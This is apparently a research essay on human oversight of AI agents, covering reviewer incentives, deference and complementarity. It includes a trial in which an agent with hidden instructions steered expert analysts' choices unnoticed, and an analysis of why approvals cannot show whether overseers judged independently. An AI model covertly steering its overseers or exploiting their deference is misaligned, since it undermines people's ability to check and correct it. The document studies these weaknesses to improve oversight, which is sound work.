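So far we have assumed that the chance of finding an error, d, stays at 80% however rare errors are. Experiments on visual search suggest that it falls as errors become rarer. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images, somewhat like baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The volunteers were still looking, but after hundreds of images without a target they became too ready to answer that nothing was there.

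In some of those misses, people gave the wrong answer by accident. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, though later work found that the effect persists with harder images even when people can make corrections. Reading an agent's budget is also very different from searching an image, but if the effect carries over even in part, it makes the incentive problem worse. If d is 60% instead of 80%, the reward needed at a 2% error rate rises from $125 to $167, and the value of the check to the firm falls from $8 to $6.

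The concern that good AI makes people less attentive predates today's agents. In 2020 Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* warned that giving AI systems too much authority could reduce people's motivation, so that drivers, for example, might stop checking their mirrors. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, some with a more accurate AI system, some with a less accurate one and some with none. Recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time on the résumés and judged applicants less accurately than those with the less accurate system. Most of the difference came from the experienced recruiters. The AI systems were simple by current standards, but the result fits the checking model.

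### Agents that managers call employees

Some companies now give their AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles and colleagues, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, and 23% said their organisation already lists AI agents on its charts.

The team then ran an experiment in January 2026, according to the trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). The analysis covers 813 of the managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets, and everyone in a field saw the same documents. A third of the managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, a third that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and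 a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes, but it did make a difference among managers whose organisations already had agents on their organisation charts.

| Managers with agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 37% | −7 points |
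| Asked for a second reviewer when asking could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

These managers found no fewer errors when they thought a human employee had written the drafts, so the word "employee" alone can't explain the result. In the checking model, a manager who feels less responsible for an error gains less from catching it. Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". But their requests for help were not unreasonable. The experiment paid them for asking when they had found fewer than half the errors and charged them for asking when they had found most. The managers in this group chose correctly whether to ask about 17 points more often under the "AI employee"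 label than under the "AI tool" label.

The subgroup behind this pattern had about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label, if it made up 23% of the final sample, as in the survey. The managers were not randomly assigned to organisations with agents on the chart, and those organisations tended to be larger. Wiles and colleagues tested whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI could explain the pattern and found no sign that they did. The evidence is strongest for the requests for a second reviewer and weakest for the shift in blame, which chance could more easily have produced. The public part of the registration doesn't mention the comparison by organisation chart, and the full analysis plan isn't public.

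The version that reached most managers left out these doubts. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of the team's Harvard Business Review article, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was an "employee". Fortune (2026) also reports the drop as applying to everyone who saw that label. A fairer reading is that the label hardly mattered for most managers, but may matter once an organisation has started to treat its agents as staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, raises the related worry that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their "agent". It also notes that controlled and long-term studies of such effects are still lacking.

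### Drafts that look finished

Reviewers can't know how many errors a document contains, so they judge by what they see. An agent's work usually looks tidy, which may lead them to expect fewer errors than there are. Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, tested this with 903 office workers. Each read a proposal to reduce requests to an IT help desk by adding a self-help site. The proposal had two basic flaws: it had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the fall in requests. One group read rough notes, another read a version that AI had polished, and the third read the polished version labelled "Early Draft" with a request for feedback.

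Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to point out the missing plan and 15% less likely to point out the wrong measure. They were also less willing to criticise, even though they spent 62% more time on the document. The label almost entirely removed the effect. Because readers spent more time but pointed out fewer problems, the polish seems to have changed how they used their time, perhaps by making them read for meaning and style instead of asking what was missing.

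Atlassian has a commercial interest in advice about teamwork. It reports relative changes without the underlying detection rates, so it's hard to tell how large the effect was. The polished text also came from a colleague, who had used AI to tidy it up. Managers and people over 45 were largely unaffected, but the experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were the most affected by good AI, so it would be rash to rely on seniority as a safeguard.

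Experienced organisations have failed to catch errors in polished documents. Fahn and Li describe a 237-page report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. It contained apparent AI errors, including citations of papers that don't exist and a misattributed legal quotation, and Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to a partial refund. Anyone who had looked up those citations would have found that the papers didn't exist.

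### Pride and reputation

One objection to the checking model is that people don't work only for bonuses. The host of the Tuck podcast said he checks what AI gives him because publishing something inaccurate would reflect badly on him. Shumsky replied that the host bears the full consequences of his own mistakes. In a large organisation, workers may share in the rewards for good output while somebody else bears most of the consequences of errors. Wharton goes further, arguing that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That conclusion comes from an economic model, and nobody has measured it in a workplace.

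Pride can enter the model in two ways. Some people enjoy catching mistakes, which adds to b. Like a cash bonus, this motive weakens as errors become rare. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who checks everything catches a mistake only once in about 63 cases. Other people would be ashamed to sign something they hadn't read, whether or not it contained an error, and this lowers k. This second motive doesn't weaken as the agent improves, so an organisation has good reason to protect it, for instance by giving reviewers enough time to read what they sign.

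There is some evidence that such motives matter, since the Taobao workers tried to rescue chats after technical problems for no extra pay. But motivation is not always enough, since experts with strong reasons to be right still sometimes defer to an agent's answer.

### What the remedies cost

Seeded errors are known mistakes that the organisation places among the agent's outputs. Suppose 8% of the items in the reviewer's queue are seeded errors and the agent gets 2% of the rest wrong, so nearly 10% of all items are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in the items they check, and earns a $30 bonus for each one, can expect $2.36 from checking an item, which is more than the $2 it costs them. For every 1,000 real cases, the organisation adds 87 seeded errors and pays about $2,570 in bonuses. Reviewers then catch 16 real errors, which would have cost $8,000. The scheme is worthwhile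 as long as each seeded error costs less than about $60 to make and handle.

In Yin and colleagues' version, reviewers earn the bonus only on seeded errors, so the firm never has to establish the truth about a disputed real case. Reviewers know what share of items is seeded, but not which ones. If the share is 8%, the bonus has to be at least $31.25. The incentive depends on the share multiplied by the bonus, and not on the agent's own error rate, so the cost no longer rises steeply as the agent improves. For reviewers who care only about average earnings, halving the share means doubling the bonus.

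The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them without reading anything else. The firm can create them by altering correct outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the agent would never make. It can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier, but the supply is limited. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two. In their simulations of data labelling, their full method, which also chooses which cases people should label, reached the same precision with 70% to 80% less money. But the simulated workers responded to incentives exactly as the model assumes, so the savings still need to be tested with real people.

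Careful reviewers may miss about 17 of the 87 seeded errors, and the firm must remove these before a customer receives a false invoice. Seeding may also help with the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

Paying reviewers for each error they catch doesn't require false documents, as seeding does. With a $125 reward, the firm in the example pays about $2,000 per 1,000 cases, which is less than the bonuses under seeding. But the firm has to confirm each catch, and the rewards become rarer and larger as the agent improves. At an error rate of 0.2%, the reviewer would need $1,250 per catch to make checking worthwhile, and would earn it once in 625 cases. Many people prefer a steady income, so a firm would have to pay them more to accept such irregular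 rewards. A reviewer who earns $125 each time the agent repeats a mistake also has little reason to report what causes it.

In Wiles and colleagues, 98% of managers in the comparison group requested another review when it was free, and 45% did when it could cost them money. Another review isn't always worth its cost to the firm. In the example, if the first reviewer carefully checks outputs with a 2% error rate, about 0.4% still contain an error. A second check is then worth $1.60 to the firm, less than the $2 it costs. At a 10% error rate, it would be worth $8. But the second reviewer has fewer errors to find, and the first may check less carefully because somebody else will check later. Two reviewers can therefore find fewer errors than one who knows that nobody else will check.

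A time quota requires reviewers to keep each case open for, say, three minutes before approving it. At $40 an hour, this costs the firm $2 per case whether or not anybody reads it, but reviewers can no longer save time by skipping the check. If most of the $2 cost of checking is time, the remaining mental effort may be worth only 40 cents. That is less than the 48 cents a reviewer expects to gain from checking at a 2% error rate, so the reviewer will check. If the cost is mainly effort, the reviewer will wait three minutes and approve the case without checking it. Atlassian's readers spent longer and found less, which suggests that time spent is a poor measure of attention.

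Personal liability replaces a reward for catching errors with a penalty for missing them. A reviewer charged $125 for each missed error has the same reason to look as one paid $125 for each error caught. Liability looks cheap because the firm pays no bonus and the reviewer carries the risk. Someone who carefully checks 1,000 cases with a 2% error rate will still miss four of the 20 errors and owe $500. Such a reviewer may ask for higher wages, leave, or reject anything doubtful, including a lot of good work.

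The burden is much heavier when the reviewer has little control. Suppose the output shows so little of what the agent did that a careful look finds only 20% of the errors. The penalty for each missed error must then rise to $500 to make looking worthwhile, and a reviewer who looks at all 1,000 cases will still miss 16 errors and owe $8,000. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

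Some workers already expect to be blamed for an agent's mistakes. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), researchers asked workers and managers about agents that would stand in for a manager. One worker expected that if the agent's advice backfired, "I'm probably the one who takes the fall". Another thought the agent would give people "something to blame", which could leave nobody responsible.

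Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a named human owner who answers for its work, and setting minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions. This is fair if the owner can see what the agent did, has time to check it, and can restrict or stop it. If a reviewer has 500 approvals to get through in a day and cannot change the agent, naming them as its owner determines who will be blamed for an error but does little to prevent it.

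## Independent judgment when an agent proposes the answer

Even reviewers with good reasons to check an agent's answer usually see it before forming their own view. Their chance of finding an error then also depends on whether they can still imagine a different answer.

### What counts as independent

A worker's judgment is independent if they would have reached it without the agent's answer, or can test it without relying on that answer. Being able to test it is enough, because few people reach all their opinions unaided. For example, an accountant who hears from a colleague that a payment belongs in last year's books can read the contract and see that the colleague is right. Deference means adopting the agent's answer because the agent gave it.

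When a reviewer nearly always agrees with a good agent, it is hard to tell from the agreement alone whether the reviewer is judging very well or not judging at all. Formal authority doesn't replace independent judgment either. A manager with the right to reject an agent's budget can't make much use of it without some idea of what a different budget would look like.

Overriding the agent doesn't prove that a reviewer is independent. A reviewer who rejects one draft in twenty to look diligent hasn't judged any of them. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) points out that people who challenge an AI agent may have no evidence and may have an interest in the outcome, for instance in credit approval. A loan officer who earns commission might use their authority to overturn the agent's refusals without judging the loans.

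It is harder to tell whether an expert has judged independently when she follows a good argument from the agent and later repeats it as her own, because her report may contain the same sentence either way. Suppose she is estimating whether an advisory service makes farms more productive. The enrolled farms were already better before they joined, so the agent suggests comparing how much they improved with how much other farms improved. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. If she checks whether they did in earlier years, and would have dropped the method if they hadn't, the judgment is hers, although the idea was the agent's. If she only remembers that the method "accounts for existing differences", she has deferred to the agent.

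Testing the agent's argument is not quite enough when several answers would pass the test. An expert who checks only the agent's answer can confirm that it is acceptable, but leaves the choice among the acceptable answers to the agent.

### How deference lets errors through

Suppose an agent gets 6% of cases wrong and a reviewer working alone gets 20% wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 20% of 6%, or 1.2% of cases. Now suppose the reviewer simply adopts the agent's answer on 80% of cases and judges only the rest independently. All the agent's errors in the first group get through, along with a fifth of those in the second:

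6% × (80% + 20% × 20%) = 5.04%.

| Share of all cases | Reviewer judges every case | Reviewer adopts 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Reviewer and agent disagree | 23.6% | 4.7% |
| Reviewer and agent agree | 76.4% | 95.3% |

A reviewer who never made a mistake would agree with this agent on 94% of cases, and one who mostly copied its answers would agree on 95.3%, so a manager who sees only the agreement rate can hardly tell them apart.

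The calculation assumes that each case has one right and one wrong answer and, more optimistically, that somebody settles every disagreement correctly. When the reviewer judges every case, the agent is right in about four out of five disagreements. If an organisation always sided with the reviewer, its error rate would be the reviewer's 20%, compared with 6% for the agent alone. An organisation has to settle about 80% of disagreements correctly just to match the agent working alone. The calculation doesn't show whether people's changes improve the result in practice.

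The agent and the reviewer can also make the same error when the reviewer doesn't defer to the agent. For example, a badly worded refund policy may mislead both. If the reviewer would independently get half of the agent's failed cases wrong, errors get through in 3% of all cases instead of 1.2%. Hiding the agent's answer from the reviewer prevents deference, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by misleading information that both rely on.

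### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), the paper summarised in the post, tested this assumption in a randomised trial. The participants were fifty analysts who had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what caused what, and had passed a test of it. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code.

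The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative whose advisory service had attracted about 40% of its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. It would extend the service if productivity rose by about 3% to 4%, but it hadn't said what it meant by productivity. The analysts therefore had to make several decisions that competent people could make differently. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

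| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time | Levels, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Each of the first four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to a Chinese news report on the trial, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). The threshold was 3% to 4%, so these choices could easily determine whether the estimate fell above or below it.

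In Cornelißen's (2026) *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a separate coin flip for each analyst and each decision determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions required the agent to argue for that option honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

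On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. This is the result one would expect if the agent's preference determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with the agent half the time by chance.

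The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. If the lean made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), above the usual limit of 5%. The trial also examined whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, also not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

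The analysts may not have kept control of the recommendation. A study of 50 people could easily miss an effect of 17 points, and the agent could also have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. In an analysis not planned in advance, the coin flips for those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst can therefore judge the final estimate independently and still make the recommendation that the coin flips predicted, because the flips had already shaped the estimate.

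Among analysts who had taken a side before the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched. This was 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed, which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. The result probably rests on a few dozen decisions, because the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in many of those the analyst may not have formed a view yet. On 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

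The analysts later remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody reading the explanations could have told which decisions the coin had settled. This doesn't prove that the analysts were deceiving themselves, because a report to a board normally gives the reasons for a choice without recording who thought of them first, and an analyst who finds an argument convincing is entitled to use it. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

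Experts have misjudged such influences before. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated prices on property listings influenced estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as heavily as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood. In the October trial, too, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect, though a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

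The trial has other limits. The team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. That could hardly have produced an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about the borderline results. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure productivity. Nearly a third of the participants had worked as analysts for two years or less.

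Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. The 86% figure measures how often the agent's preference prevailed, and it can't be used to estimate how often experts would accept a mistake. An expert with no strong preference between two sound methods saves time by taking the agent's suggestion, without losing accuracy.

The hidden instructions also made the agent argue for one side more consistently than an ordinary agent might. But even without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of the team's runs. A board that hired ten analysts who used the same agent might therefore receive ten matching reports and mistake them for ten independent opinions. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus. In a post about its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern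 that AI's analytical habits could influence our understanding of the economy and society.

### Whether deference makes oversight empty

Some researchers conclude that human approval often adds nothing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make most of this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They first argue that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works, because it can take too many different sequences of actions to test them all before deployment, and reading the finished output misses some kinds of error. This seems right for agents whose mistakes are serious or hard to undo, though at the support desk a random check of closed cases might be enough.

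An overseer can catch an agent's wrong decision only by reaching a different conclusion. Someone who would approve whatever the agent proposed gives no more protection against errors than a delay would. Approval can still serve other purposes, such as making sure that a named person knows about a payment before it leaves the account.

The argument then depends on the empirical claim that overseers mostly defer. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on anchoring, which finds that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They add that agents produce more material than anyone can follow and ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. The October trial supports the claim for choices between defensible options. The claim is weaker for plain mistakes, since the managers whom Wiles and colleagues studied did poorly but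 still found about a third of the errors in their documents.

Nobody has measured how often overseers defer across ordinary jobs. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, August 2026) catalogues what could go wrong when agents perform or assist with 2,078 job tasks. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, generated 8,356 scenarios, and the finished catalogue also includes 233 real incidents and failures. Agents' erroneous actions make up 30.6% of the scenarios in the catalogue, and the erosion of workers' abilities, including their ability to oversee the agent, makes up 21.3%. These percentages show how often the model generated a risk, not how often it occurs, and the prompt had told the model to consider how workers interact with agents. The catalogue is still a sensible list of risks to look for, since 45 workers rated a sample of the scenarios from their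 own jobs at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. It also indicates that keeping a worker involved doesn't make an agent safe, because most of the scenarios in these two groups arise when the agent assists a worker.

Finally, an approval looks the same whether the overseer judged the case or deferred to the agent, and the trial suggests that asking overseers for their reasons won't reliably reveal which they did. If all of this holds, an organisation can't treat its approvals as evidence that overseers judged the cases themselves.

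Even so, such a review gives some protection, so "empty" is probably too strong a word for it. In the earlier calculation, the reviewer who adopted 80% of the agent's answers reduced the errors that got through from 6% to 5%. A manager who assumed the review was independent would expect a much larger reduction.

A more fundamental objection is that people should defer to a better judge. A reviewer who knows only that the agent errs on 6% of cases and that they themselves err on 20% should back the agent whenever the two disagree. Reviewers who refuse to defer can lose the benefit of a more accurate agent. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool performed better than two-thirds of radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They often overrode the tool when it was confident. In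 the October trial, only 6% of analyses with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 55% of those without it, and the median time was 65 minutes instead of 90. The comparison group was just 11 analysts who had chosen to work without AI, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. Still, an analyst would have had good reason to trust this agent's code.

If an agent judges a kind of case better than its reviewer does, the reviewer may be right to accept every answer, but the approval is then not a safeguard. The organisation could save the reviewer's time by letting the agent act alone. It would also need to know that the agent is the better judge, which can't be inferred from the approvals of people who defer to it. Someone has to compare the agent's answers with results or with judgments made without it.

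Being better on average isn't enough to justify deferring to an agent either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Deference that would help an average reader can make the best ones worse. An agent's skill at writing code is also no reason to defer to it on whether a cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield for the money it spends. In the October trial, the analysts received both the code and an answer to that question from the same agent in the same conversation, so trust in the code could easily spread to the answer.

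### Protecting the reviewer's own view

A judgment-first protocol requires workers to record their own view before seeing the agent's. This prevents the agent's answer from becoming the starting point. Cornelißen recommends a simple version, in which people note which way they lean before they write the prompt. The switching result suggests that this won't be enough on its own, because most analysts who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. The record would still let an organisation see which views changed after people saw the agent's answer, and later find out whether the changes were improvements.

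A full independent judgment on every case is expensive. At the support desk, spending 16 minutes on a hard case costs $10.67. In the earlier calculation, independent judgment lowered the rate of errors that got through by 3.84 percentage points, which saves $2.30 per case when an error costs $60. An error would have to cost about $278 for the savings to cover the reviewer's time, even if settling the extra disagreements were free and always produced the right answer. A one-minute note costs 67 cents, but a view formed in a minute may be worth little on a difficult case.

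Agents create a further difficulty because many decisions arise partway through the work. An analyst can't record a view on how to weight the farms before realising that weighting is a choice. The agent would have to stop when it reached such a decision, explain it and ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest agents that do this, and agents that present the best argument for each option. Their trial varied only which side the agent took, so it doesn't show how well either idea would work.

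Showing alternatives addresses one weakness the trial revealed, which is that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. But an agent that writes both arguments can still write one of them better, and a hurried reader may look only for its recommendation. A more robust method for data analysis is to have the agent run every combination of options. Four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses, which an agent can run quickly. If 15 of the estimates exceed the board's threshold, the choices hardly matter. If eight do, the board needs to know that the answer depends on what it means by productivity, which it can decide for itself. Before he puts his name to an analysis, Turner similarly wants to be able to explain how other choices would change his conclusions.

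In a blind second opinion, another worker judges the case without seeing the agent's answer or the first reviewer's. This requires a full judgment each time, so it makes most sense for high-stakes decisions and small random samples. A sample can also be used to measure how much reviewers defer to the agent. With the error rates used earlier, blind reviewers should disagree with the agent on about 47 of 200 cases. If equally able reviewers who saw its answers disagreed on only nine, they were probably adopting most of its answers. At 16 minutes per case, the 200 blind reviews would cost about $2,100. The second worker should not consult the same agent or another copy of the same model, since the matching choices in 91% of runs show that this would add little independence.

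### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes systems as high-risk if, for example, they screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The support desk's refund agent would normally fall outside this category. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

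These provisions give overseers the means to disagree with a system, but they don't require anyone to show that an overseer formed an independent view. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still not notice it in their own decision. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. Article 14 comes closest to requiring a second opinion in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, the rule doesn't require them to judge without knowing which match the system proposed.

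When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 14 in uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An organisation that uses a high-risk system should therefore check the current amended text for the date that applies to it.

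## When a person and an agent together beat either alone

An overseer who judges every case independently can still make the results worse by overruling the agent when it is right. Before an organisation assigns a person to oversee an agent, it needs to know whether the two together do better than either alone.

### Complementarity and the weaker claim

Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that a worker and an agent together outperform whichever of them does better alone. A weaker claim, often called augmentation, is that the worker does better with the agent than without it.

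Suppose a worker alone gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and an agent alone gets 940. The worker then reviews the agent's answers, corrects 20 of its 60 mistakes and changes 40 of its right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 920 right. That is 120 more than the worker gets alone, so the weaker claim holds, but 20 fewer than the agent gets alone, so complementarity fails. At the support desk's $60 per error, the 20 extra errors cost $1,200, and a minute of the worker's time on each case costs another $667.

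Many experiments can test whether people do better with AI (augmentation) but not whether the two together beat either alone (complementarity), because they never test the AI by itself. For example, *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas with or without AI, alone or with a colleague. Individuals with AI matched pairs without it. This is good evidence for augmentation, but the experiment doesn't show what the AI would have proposed by itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 451 experiments that compared people with and without generative AI, and only 54 could also be used to test for complementarity.

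### What the worker has to contribute

A worker can improve on an agent only if they have information the agent lacks and can tell when to use it. At the support desk, a worker may have heard that a warehouse flooded yesterday, while the agent's records still show the warehouse's parcels as shipped. This helps if the worker applies it to parcels from that warehouse, but a worker who starts doubting every delivery record will change answers that were right.

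Let p be the agent's error rate, d the share of its errors that the worker corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the worker spoils. Review reduces errors when

p × d > (1 − p) × f.

In the example, the worker corrects a third of the agent's wrong answers (d) and spoils about 4.3% of its right ones (f), so review helps only if the agent gets more than about 11% of cases wrong. If the agent were wrong on 20% of 1,000 cases, the same worker would correct 67 answers and spoil 34. Together they would get 833 cases right, compared with 800 for either alone. As the agent improves, the worker has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

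Tests from 2026 suggest that people often know something useful, but that it is hard to tell when. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people recruited online answer 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was true. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Always choosing the right answer in these conflicts would raise the score to 78%, but someone would have to choose correctly in 55% of them just to match Sonnet.

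The team tried to automate the choice, mainly by comparing how confident the people and the model were. Across 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar result with a weaker model, GPT-5-mini. The people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the best rule captured 0.4 of those 8.9 percentage points.

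Both teams used online participants, and specialists might have been better at judging when to trust themselves. But Shi and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, so people probably have less to add in work that an agent does well. Showing people the model's suggestions didn't solve the problem either, because they then corrected fewer of its mistakes.

Even a perfectly rational person can struggle to gain from AI when its quality is uncertain, according to Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. A forecaster who knows exactly how reliable the AI is can profit from any new information it provides. One who knows only that it is somewhat informative can be sure of a gain only if

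γ < δ × n.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the forecaster's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the forecaster's predictions that is noise. If δ is 0.2 and half the variation is noise, γ must be below 0.1. For an expert whose predictions have only a tenth of their variation from noise, γ must be below 0.02. In real forecasting data, people and language models tended to make the same errors. Telling the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced this overlap but did not reliably remove it.

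Combining several independent judgments can remove the need to decide whom to believe in each case. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. However, this approach still requires people to diagnose every case.

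### When people hand in worse work than the model's

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that the value people added depended on how good their model was. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report or analysing a statistical test. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no AI. Graders with over five years' experience in the field marked the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and $30 for a grade of 5 or more.

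For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also collected answers from the models alone and applied the same grading standard.

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0–6.0 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People improved the weaker models' drafts, producing better work than either those models or people working without AI. With the strongest models, their work scored roughly a point or more below the model's own. Each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%, but their grades stayed the same.

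Participants wrote their own prompts in a chat window, so some may have asked for only part of the work or left out half the brief. The experiment doesn't show that they crossed out good paragraphs. Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard and also that they pull the work towards their own level. If they were settling, they settled too early, because 4.3 was below the grade that would have doubled their pay.

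The tasks were also self-contained, with no client or company history to draw on, so participants had little chance to know something the model didn't. Such knowledge is one of the main reasons to involve people in real work. The experiment tested chat assistants from 2025 or earlier, rather than agents. An agent that finishes the job by itself gives people fewer chances to make the result worse along the way, though a reviewer can still do so at the end.

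### How overrating an agent can lower output

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, propose a different way for a better model to produce worse results: workers overrate it and stop checking too soon. In their economic model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends time t reviewing the result. The worker's total output is

(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀).

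The first part is the chance that a project succeeds, where s is the scale of the AI and α is how well scale translates into success at this task. The second part is the number of projects that fit into the worker's capacity C when each takes a setup time t₀. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α.

In a hypothetical example, a worker believes α is twice its true value. Setup takes 10 minutes, and 10 minutes of review rescues a failed project 63% of the time.

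| AI succeeds alone | Worker believes | Review per project | Successes per hour | With an accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11.5 minutes | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 18% | 33% | 5.3 minutes | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 29% | 50% | None | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 75% | None | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 18% to 29%, the worker stops reviewing, and output falls below what it was with no AI. The problem disappears once the AI is good enough that skipping review is the right choice. But in the model, a failed project has no value but does no harm. If failures cost money, as at the support desk, skipping review makes sense only with a much better AI. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit when it improves, but more slowly.

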